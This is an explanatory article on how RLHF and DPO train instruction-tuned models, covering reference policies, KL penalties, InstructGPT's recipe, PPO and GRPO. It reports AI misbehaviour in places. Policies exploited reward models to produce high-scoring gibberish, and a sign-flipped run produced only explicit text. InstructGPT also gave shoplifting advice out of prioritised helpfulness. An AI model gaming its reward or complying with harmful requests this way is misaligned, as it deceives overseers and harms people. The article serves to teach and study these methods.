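# RLHF and direct preference optimisation: how instruction-tuned checkpoints are made and used as reference weights

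## Base models, checkpoints and the two meanings of reference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two ways of training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers apply them to a model that can already predict text to produce the kind of model used in chat products, which answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. RLHF fits a separate network to the judgements, then trains the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. DPO, introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the judgements. Both methods produce a file of weights, the numbers that determine how a network behaves. Researchers now also subtract one model's weights from another's, then study the difference or add it to a third model.

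### What a base model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 after some prompt, and gives a full stop a probability of 0.5 after "Paris", then the answer "Paris." has a probability of 0.3. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it and repeats.

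A model that assigns probabilities to answers in this way is also called a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) explicitly treats the prompt as the situation and the answer as the action.

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it assigns higher probability to the text of a huge corpus, mostly web pages. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests on base models, gives the usual definition of a base model as one that has had pretraining but no post-training. Post-training is the general name for everything developers do after pretraining to make a model follow instructions.

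The pretraining objective does not favour answering a question over continuing it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2026) notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web. Lambert also gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly supplied George W. Bush, then drifted through the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and a note on the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base model, replied with two sentences on Bush and the dates of his presidency, then stopped.

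### The chain of checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at one point in training. The usual recipe starts from the base model checkpoint. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer continues training with the same next-token loss used to train the base model, but on example prompts and good answers. The examples follow a chat template, a fixed layout with marker tokens that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Preference training, by RLHF or DPO, starts from the SFT checkpoint. The instruct checkpoint is the one the developer finally releases for use as an assistant.

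Few developers publish the steps in between. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, did so at three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Each size has a Llama 3.1 base model, an SFT checkpoint, a DPO checkpoint and a final checkpoint after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. From such a chain one can compute two differences that are easy to confuse:

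- The base-to-instruct difference is the final weights minus the base weights. For Tülu 3 it sums the effects of SFT, DPO and RLVR.
- The preference-stage difference is the weights after RLHF or DPO minus the SFT weights from which that stage began. For Tülu 3 it isolates DPO.

Scores along the 405B chain show why the distinction matters. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, rose from 30.4% to 49.8%. The average over six safety tests fell slightly, from 87.7 to 85.5, and the score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 63.4 to 59.9 before RLVR raised it to 67.3. The SFT checkpoint had the highest safety score in the chain, so in this model the weight difference between the SFT and DPO checkpoints is not the part of the weights that holds safety.

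Computing either difference also requires access to the checkpoints being compared. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family released with every intermediate checkpoint. Alibaba has not released the base model for Qwen 3 32B, a comparable model, so outsiders cannot compute its base-to-instruct difference. The chain of checkpoints may also branch. Lambert reports that leading developers now run many rounds of training, and that some train several specialist models and merge their weights. A merged checkpoint has no single parent whose weights can be subtracted from its own.

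The word "base" has also become less exact, because many developers add a phase called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines this as an intermediate phase on more specialised data, often including code, mathematics and text in instruction format. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models get some instruction data during midtraining. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, and the checkpoint they release as the base comes after this phase. Subtracting such a base from its instruct checkpoint therefore misses whatever the model learned about instructions during midtraining. Developers also differ in which training they complete before releasing a base, so the base-to-instruct difference covers different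 training for different models.

### The reference policy and its origins

RLHF began with games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. One network learned to predict their choices while another trained to score well by those predictions. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues then applied the method to text. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue stories in a happier or more descriptive style. For summaries they used 60,000, and the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. In *Learning to summarize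 from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summaries with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-weight model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used the procedure to train InstructGPT to follow a wide range of instructions.

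The move to text brought a new problem. A robot controller starts from random weights and has nothing to lose, whereas GPT-2 already wrote fluent English. Ziegler and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of the starting model and charged the policy for departing from it. For an answer y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximise was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here r is the score from the reward model, the network that predicts human choices; π is the policy in training; π_ref is the frozen copy, called the reference policy; and β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from π_ref. When the team left out this penalty in a test that scored text automatically for cheerfulness, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly", which scored highly but were not coherent English.

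Stiennon and colleagues used their SFT model as the reference policy. They penalised the trained policy for diverging from it, both to prevent collapse onto a single kind of answer and to keep answers close to the texts on which the reward model trained, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. Lambert describes the instruction-tuned model as still the most common choice of reference, though an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint can take its place.

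The penalty keeps the model close to the reference policy but does not affect whether the reward is a good one. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this by accident when a programming error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Training then pushed the model towards the lowest ratings while still holding it to natural language. Because labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model was producing only such text, whatever the prompt, by the time the researchers woke up.

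### Reference weights

In the other sense, a reference is a finished checkpoint whose weights someone later subtracts from, adds to or compares with another model's. For example, Safe LoRA, a method for keeping a model safe while a user fine-tunes it, uses the difference in weights between an aligned checkpoint and its base to guide which weight changes to allow.

A reference policy is used during training, and only through the probabilities it gives to answers. The training program never adds its weights to anything, and the developer can discard it when the run ends. Reference weights are used after training, as plain numbers, and they need not have had any part in the run. A base model can supply the reference weights for an instruct checkpoint even though no penalty kept the checkpoint close to it during training. The SFT checkpoint often fills both roles. It restrains the DPO run as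 the reference policy, and afterwards one subtracts its weights from those of the trained model to get the preference-stage difference.

The two uses also measure different things, since the penalty depends on the model's outputs rather than its weights. Reordering the hidden units inside a layer, with matching changes to the next layer, would alter many weights but leave every output, and so the penalty, unchanged. A strong penalty during training therefore keeps the answers near those of the reference policy but doesn't directly limit how far the weights move.

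### KL divergence

The average of the log ratio in the penalty, over answers drawn from the policy, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same answers,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Two identical distributions give zero. Swapping the two distributions in the example gives 0.511 nats. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a true distance, although researchers often call it one.

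If the reference policy instead gives A a probability of only 0.01 and training still ends at 0.9, the divergence is 3.82, about ten times as large. With β at 0.1, the deduction from the average reward rises from 0.04 to 0.38. Measured in this direction, the divergence heavily penalises a policy for often producing outputs that were rare under the reference policy.

Real answers have many tokens, so there are too many possible answers to list. Training code instead samples answers from the policy and averages the log ratio over them. For the cheerful-story task, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during the run to hold the divergence near 10 nats. At that divergence, a typical 24-token continuation was about 22,000 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference policy, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

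### Rank, singular directions and LoRA

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. A layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix to produce another list. When two checkpoints share an architecture, subtracting each matrix in one from its counterpart in the other gives a matrix, usually written ΔW, containing what training added.

A ΔW with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) has rank 1, because the top row is twice the bottom one. It maps the input (1, 2) to (10, 5), which is five times as long. It maps (2, −1) to (0, 0), so training changed nothing for inputs along that line. The matrix's singular direction on the input side is the line through (1, 2), and its singular direction on the output side is the line through (2, 1), which contains every output. The stretching factor, 5, is the singular value. A larger matrix is a sum of such rank-1 pieces, each with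 its own pair of directions and its own singular value, and its rank is the number of pieces whose singular value is not zero. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, a few directions describe nearly all of the change.

To compare two weight differences, researchers often write each one out as a single long vector and compute the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Doubling every entry of a weight difference gives a similarity of 1 with the original, and reversing every sign gives −1. A value of 0 means the two changes are at right angles. Cosine similarity ignores size, so a tiny change and a huge one can have a similarity of 1.

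Low rank is also the idea behind LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original matrix W₀ and trained only an addition to it, which they built as the product of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A:

W = W₀ + BA

The rank of the addition can be at most the width of B, which is also the height of A. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the original model. The GPT-3 matrices that Hu and colleagues adapted have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, so a full update to one of them has about 151 million entries, while a rank-1 update needs 24,576 numbers. They found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried. With rank 4, on two kinds of attention matrix, the file to store for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, though running the model still required the original weights. A user can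 switch tasks by subtracting one BA and adding another.

Those were narrow tasks, such as turning questions into database queries. For preference training, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reviews work in which RLHF with LoRA on LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning, and other work in which very small ranks were enough for reinforcement learning. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that researchers still know little about how the low-rank additions from SFT and from reinforcement learning differ. LoRA results show only that a low-rank change can be enough. When a developer trains all the weights, the change may not be low-rank, so its rank has to be measured.

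## How RLHF trains a model, step by step

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three steps: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model on people's rankings of answers, and reinforcement learning with that model's scores as the reward. Lambert describes this as the accepted way to post-train a language model around the time of ChatGPT's release, and as the foundation of later recipes. Those recipes have more stages, more data and often a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The InstructGPT recipe is therefore dated, but it is well documented because OpenAI published the dataset sizes, the coefficients and several variants that failed.

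The starting point was GPT-3, OpenAI's base model from 2020, in versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights.

### Prompts and labellers

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote example answers and ranked the models' answers. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that measured how often they agreed with researchers on rankings and on which texts were sensitive. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

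Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for testing models. Labellers wrote prompts for the earliest version, because customers rarely gave instructions to a base model. The team took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and never split a customer's prompts between the training and test sets. In the reward model's data, 45.6% of customer prompts asked for open-ended writing, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for brainstorming. About 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

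| Step | Training prompts | Written by labellers | Sent by customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Much of the method's appeal is that once a reward model exists, the developer can train on any prompt without paying anyone to answer it or judge the result, as the last row shows.

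### Supervised fine-tuning

The team trained GPT-3 on the written answers for 16 epochs (passes through the data). The loss on held-out answers, the usual measure of when to stop, was lowest after one epoch and then got worse, a sign that the model was memorising its examples. But the reward model's scores and people's ratings both kept improving with further epochs, so the team used the reward model's scores to choose the final SFT checkpoint. The loss can get worse while the model's answers improve because it depends on the probability the model gives to one particular human answer. A model can write a good answer while giving that one a low probability.

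OpenAI used this 16-epoch checkpoint as the baseline in its evaluations, but started reinforcement learning from a separate checkpoint, made by fine-tuning GPT-3 for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The two-epoch checkpoint also served as the frozen reference policy. Computing how the preference stage changed InstructGPT's weights therefore requires subtracting the two-epoch weights from the final ones. Subtracting the better-known 16-epoch weights would mix in the difference between the two supervised runs.

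### From rankings to scores

To build a reward model, a developer replaces a language model's last layer, which produces token probabilities, with a small layer that outputs a single score. OpenAI used one reward model with 6 billion weights for policies of every size. A 175-billion-weight version could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable, and reinforcement learning with it would have needed much more compute. Mostly for historical reasons, the final reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public question-answering and reading datasets, but starting from plain GPT-3 or an SFT model gave similar results.

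People supplied rankings, not numbers. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is

P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a network whose output can be any number. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is an unrestricted score, and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives

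P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

The logistic, or sigmoid, function σ turns any number into a probability. If one answer scores 1.2 and another 0.2, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first is 73%. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same probability. Because only the gap matters, the zero point is arbitrary. Before reinforcement learning, the team shifted all scores so that the answers written by labellers averaged zero. A positive score then meant that the reward model rated an answer higher than the average labeller-written one.

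The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all preferences fit on one scale. If answer A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, then A must score 2 higher than C, which implies an 88% preference for A over C. No set of scores can describe a group of labellers who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A single score also cannot show that two groups want different things. If 73% of labellers like a blunt answer and the rest dislike it, the reward model scores the blunt answer 1 higher than the alternative.

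To fit the scores, training makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Ouyang and colleagues minimised

loss(θ) = − (1 / C(K, 2)) · E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

θ stands for the reward model's weights, x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l is the one they ranked lower. K is the number of answers in the ranking, C(K, 2) is the number of pairs among them, and E is an average over the data. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they chose the other. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. That strength is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so choices to which the model gave a lower probability change its weights more.

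Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so 33,207 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the team dropped ties. At first the team shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. An answer in a nine-way ranking appears in eight pairs, so one pass could use it in eight separate updates. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one update. This also saved computation, since the network processed each answer only once. The factor 1/C(K, 2) stops prompts with long rankings from dominating the loss.

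A ranking records only which answer is better, but many labellers are also asked how much better it is, and later developers have tried to use those ratings. For Llama 2, according to Lambert, Meta subtracted a margin inside the σ, so that a pair rated far apart needed a wider gap in scores. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains, and most reward models still use the loss without one.

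### How well the reward model predicted people

OpenAI's training labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate set of labellers, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other on 77.3%.

The team split its labellers into five groups to test whether reward models were learning the preferences of particular people. It trained the models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. They predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%. The drop is small, though all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions.

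Disagreement among labellers limits how accurate a reward model can be, so an accuracy of 72.4% is not necessarily poor. The limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons, which can't be worked out from the agreement rate of 72.6% alone. If labellers were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, a perfect predictor would be right only 72.6% of the time. If 84% of labellers favoured the more popular answer in every comparison, pairs of labellers would still agree about 73% of the time, but a perfect predictor would be right 84% of the time. OpenAI's reward model could therefore have been close to the best possible or more than ten points short of it.

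### The objective

Reinforcement learning then used the reward model in place of the labellers. In each episode the policy received a customer's prompt and sampled one complete answer, and the reward model scored it. The quantity to maximise was

objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β · log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · E_pretrain[ log π_RL(x) ]

φ stands for the policy's weights, π_RL is the policy in training and π_SFT is the frozen two-epoch model. The first average is taken over prompts and the policy's sampled answers, and it contains the reward score and the drift penalty that Ziegler and colleagues had introduced three years earlier. The second average is taken over ordinary pretraining text and rewards the policy for still predicting it well. OpenAI called the method PPO-ptx when it included this second term and PPO when γ, the term's coefficient, was zero. The name InstructGPT refers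 to the PPO-ptx models.

Suppose an answer scores 2.0, β is 0.1, and the answer is about 148 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 5, so the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the penalised reward is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5.

In practice the training code applies the penalty token by token. The log-ratio for the whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. If the answer has four tokens with log-ratios of 2, 0, 3 and 0, the code deducts 0.2 at the first token and 0.3 at the third. It adds the reward model's score of 2.0 only at the last token, when the answer is complete. The total is still 1.5, but the training signal now shows where in the answer the policy departed from the reference. If the policy assigns a token a lower probability than the reference did, the log-ratio is negative and the code adds a small bonus at that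 token.

The actual β was 0.02, a fifth of the value in the example, so the same answer would have kept 1.9 of its 2.0 points. At that setting, an answer's log-ratio has to grow by 50 to cancel one extra point of score. The team chose the value using human ratings, which were poor for models trained with β at 0 or 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. With no penalty, the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes, and with a very large one it can barely change.

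### From one score to many tokens

The reward model judges a whole answer, whereas the weights determine the probability of each token. There is also no direct way to trace the score back to the weights, because sampling a token is a discrete choice and has no slope. Policy gradient methods get round this with a piece of calculus. The slope of log π is the slope of π divided by π, so

∇E[R] = Σ R(y) · ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) · R(y) · ∇log π(y) = E[ R(y) · ∇log π(y) ]

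where ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is an average over answers that the policy itself produces, so training can estimate it from samples. In effect, each update raises the log-probability of every sampled answer in proportion to its reward.

Using the rewards directly makes the updates very noisy. If two answers score 5 and 6, the update pushes up the probability of both, and pushes the better one only slightly more. Subtracting a baseline of 5.5 turns the rewards into −0.5 and +0.5, so the update now lowers the probability of the worse answer. The subtraction does not bias the average update, because the probabilities always add up to one and so their gradients sum to zero. The difference between the policy's reward and its expected reward is called the advantage.

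InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). PPO's baseline usually comes from a second trained network, the value function, which estimates at each token how much reward is still to come, given the text so far. OpenAI's value function had 6 billion weights and began as a copy of the reward model. Training normally minimises the squared difference between the value function's estimate and the reward that followed.

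With these estimates, PPO can assign a separate advantage to each token:

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + λ·δ_{t+1} + λ²·δ_{t+2} + …

V(s_t) is the value estimate before token t, and r_t is the reward at that token, which is just the penalty except at the end of the answer. If the estimate is 1.0 before a token and 1.4 after it, and the token's penalty is 0.1, then δ is −0.1 + 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.3, so the token made the answer's prospects better than expected. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead to look. At 0, the advantage depends only on the next estimate, which may be wrong. At 1, the estimates in between cancel, and the advantage is the reward the answer earned from that point minus the first estimate. This result is accurate on average but noisy. The general formula also discounts distant rewards, but OpenAI applied no discount, so a reward at the end of a long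 answer counted in full.

### Clipping

Generating answers takes a lot of computation, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by a ratio ρ, the probability of the token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Left alone, that correction invites trouble, since training can keep raising ρ for any token with a positive advantage. Schulman and colleagues therefore limited it:

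L = E[ min( ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t ) ]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest edge. OpenAI used an ε of 0.2 for InstructGPT, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it and its advantage is positive, raising the probability increases L only until the probability reaches 0.12. Beyond that, the slope of L is zero, so the token has no further effect on the weights. If the advantage is negative, the same thing happens below 0.08.

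Taking the minimum makes the limit one-sided. Suppose updates for other tokens have lowered this token's probability from 0.10 to 0.05 even though its advantage A is positive. The ratio is 0.5, and the smaller of 0.5·A and 0.8·A is the unclipped 0.5·A, which still has a nonzero gradient. Training can therefore undo a change of any size in the wrong direction, but the objective stops increasing once a change in the right direction passes 20%.

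The evidence for clipping came from seven simulated robot tasks, a setting very different from language. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the best version that instead used a KL penalty between successive policies averaged 0.74. With neither safeguard, the average was −0.39, worse than random, mostly because of a very low score on one task.

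Clipping and the drift penalty both compare the policy with an older copy of itself. Clipping uses the copy that generated the current batch, so the copy changes with every batch. The penalty always uses the frozen reference policy. InstructGPT's training covered 256,000 episodes in 500 batches of 512. The code split each batch into eight parts and made one update from each. Clipping restrained the policy within those eight updates, but only the penalty restrained its total drift over the 500 batches.

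### The alignment tax and the pretraining term

In their first PPO runs, which used no pretraining text, the researchers found that the model got worse at several standard tests. They called this an alignment tax, a loss of ability that comes with making a model do what people want. They considered it a practical danger because a high tax gives developers a reason to use unaligned models.

They added the pretraining term to fix this. For every update, the code also computed a next-token update on text from GPT-3's pretraining data, multiplied it by γ = 27.8 and added it to the PPO update. The run used eight times as many pretraining examples as episodes, which doubled the training time. The scores below are for the 175-billion-weight models with worked examples of the task in the prompt.

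| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passage questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining text restored most of the performance lost during PPO, and the model outscored GPT-3 on HellaSwag. The recovery was less complete without worked examples in the prompt. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5 without examples, the PPO model 13.1 and the PPO-ptx model only 15.2. The 16-epoch SFT model scored 15.8 on the same test, so supervised fine-tuning alone could cause most of that loss. With worked examples, the SFT model scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3. It had evidently kept the skill but used it less readily without them.

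The team also tried a stronger drift penalty on the 1.3-billion-weight model as an alternative to the pretraining term. Raising β to 2.0, a hundred times the normal value, with GPT-3 as the reference policy, did not fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and it caused a large drop in reward. One likely reason the scores did not fully recover is that the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts. It doesn't measure how the model changes on other kinds of text, which the pretraining term covers directly.

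Ouyang and colleagues warned that this remedy, training on pretraining text, may bring back undesirable behaviour found in that text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-weight model gave true and informative answers 52% of the time without the pretraining term and 29% with it, by automatic scoring. At 175 billion weights the gap was smaller, 75% against 69%.

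The whole procedure took little compute compared with pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO-ptx took 60 petaflop/s-days, while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at a thousand trillion operations per second.

### What changed in the answers

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 85% of the time on prompts from customers whose data was kept out of training. When GPT-3 was also given a prefix of examples to get it to follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Labellers who had produced no training data had similar preferences.

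Those comparisons combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A comparison with the 16-epoch SFT model comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. InstructGPT won it 73.4% of the time, a lead of about one point in Bradley–Terry terms. The choice of prompts mattered as well. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time to GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and 79% of the time to GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0. FLAN and T0 are large collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. Such collections consist mostly of classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically but made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

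InstructGPT also invented facts less often. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, 21% of its answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it could still accept a false premise, and when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It also hedged on simple questions. The researchers suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the reward model appears to have learned to reward hedging in general.

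InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, so its relative toxicity depended on the prompt. When told to continue a text respectfully, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When told to use biased and offensive language, the largest InstructGPT model averaged 0.40 on an automatic toxicity scale, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.

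The team found that InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. One of its tests, Winogender, uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measures how evenly the model divides probability between them. A perfectly even split scores 1. GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. When the prompt asked for unbiased language, GPT-3's score rose to 0.796 and InstructGPT's fell to 0.696.

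### Helpfulness came first

OpenAI told labellers producing the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it reversed the order, so that in most cases a more truthful and harmless answer should rank above a more helpful one. The 85% preference for InstructGPT was therefore measured by a stricter standard than the one used for its training data.

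One published sample shows the effect of training instructions that prioritised helpfulness. The prompt was a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with a list of similar questions, as a base model might. InstructGPT gave advice about quiet parts of the shop, switching bar codes and bribing an employee. The researchers attributed this directly to the priority on helpfulness and wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when the result could cause harm.

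The researchers considered training the model to refuse but left it for later work. Different products carry different risks, so they thought developers would probably want to decide after training what a model refuses. They also worried that a model might learn to refuse innocent requests. The data would have given the model little practice at refusing, since labellers tagged only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts and 0.9% of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) prompts as containing sensitive content. Human raters judged the SFT baseline, which had no reinforcement learning, the least toxic model, although labellers also liked its continuations least.

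The founding example of RLHF was thus trained mainly to be useful. The algorithm makes outputs that the reward model scores highly more likely, and the reward model reflects what labellers were told to prefer. Whether an RLHF checkpoint declines harmful requests depends on those instructions, so having gone through RLHF is weak evidence that a model's weights reflect much safety training.

### What replaced PPO

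PPO needs up to four networks at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. The value function is often as large as the policy, and Lambert notes that researchers haven't settled on how to train one from a language model. For these reasons, many pipelines now use methods that don't need a value function.

The best known is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline:

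A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so GRPO is simpler than PPO but doesn't assign credit token by token. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and usually adds the drift penalty directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

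Dividing by the standard deviation produces unusually strong updates from prompts that the policy nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. For example, if only one answer in eight is right, that answer's advantage is about 2.6. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division to remove this bias, but it may learn less from hard problems that the policy solves only once.

Other successors change the clipping. Under PPO and GRPO, a token drops out of the update once its ratio has moved past the limit in the favoured direction. This can exclude rare but important tokens, such as those in a key reasoning step. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) computes one ratio for the whole answer, averaged over its length, because the reward also applies to the whole answer. Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) limits each token's weight but keeps every token in the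 update.

The drift penalty has become less common too. In RLVR, many developers switch it off entirely, so the run has no reference policy.

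## How direct preference optimisation replaces the reward model

RLHF trains a reward model on preference pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the solution to this reinforcement learning problem can be written as an exact formula. They rearranged the formula into a loss that trains the policy directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling of answers during training.

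### The best policy for a given reward

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, without InstructGPT's extra pretraining term. For each prompt x, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where the answers y come from π. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over those same answers, so the two terms combine into one average:

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

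Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise. The reward term becomes r/β, which is the logarithm of exp(r/β), so it can move inside the other logarithm:

E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values don't add up to one. Their sum over all possible answers is the partition function:

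Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

Dividing the denominator by Z(x) produces a proper distribution, π*, and leaves a separate term to make up for the division. The quantity to minimise is now

KL( π ‖ π* ) − log Z(x)

with

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference policy, but not on π, so it does not affect which policy is best. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

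Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning. It was hard to use with language models because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^113 possible 24-token answers.

### Two answers, worked through

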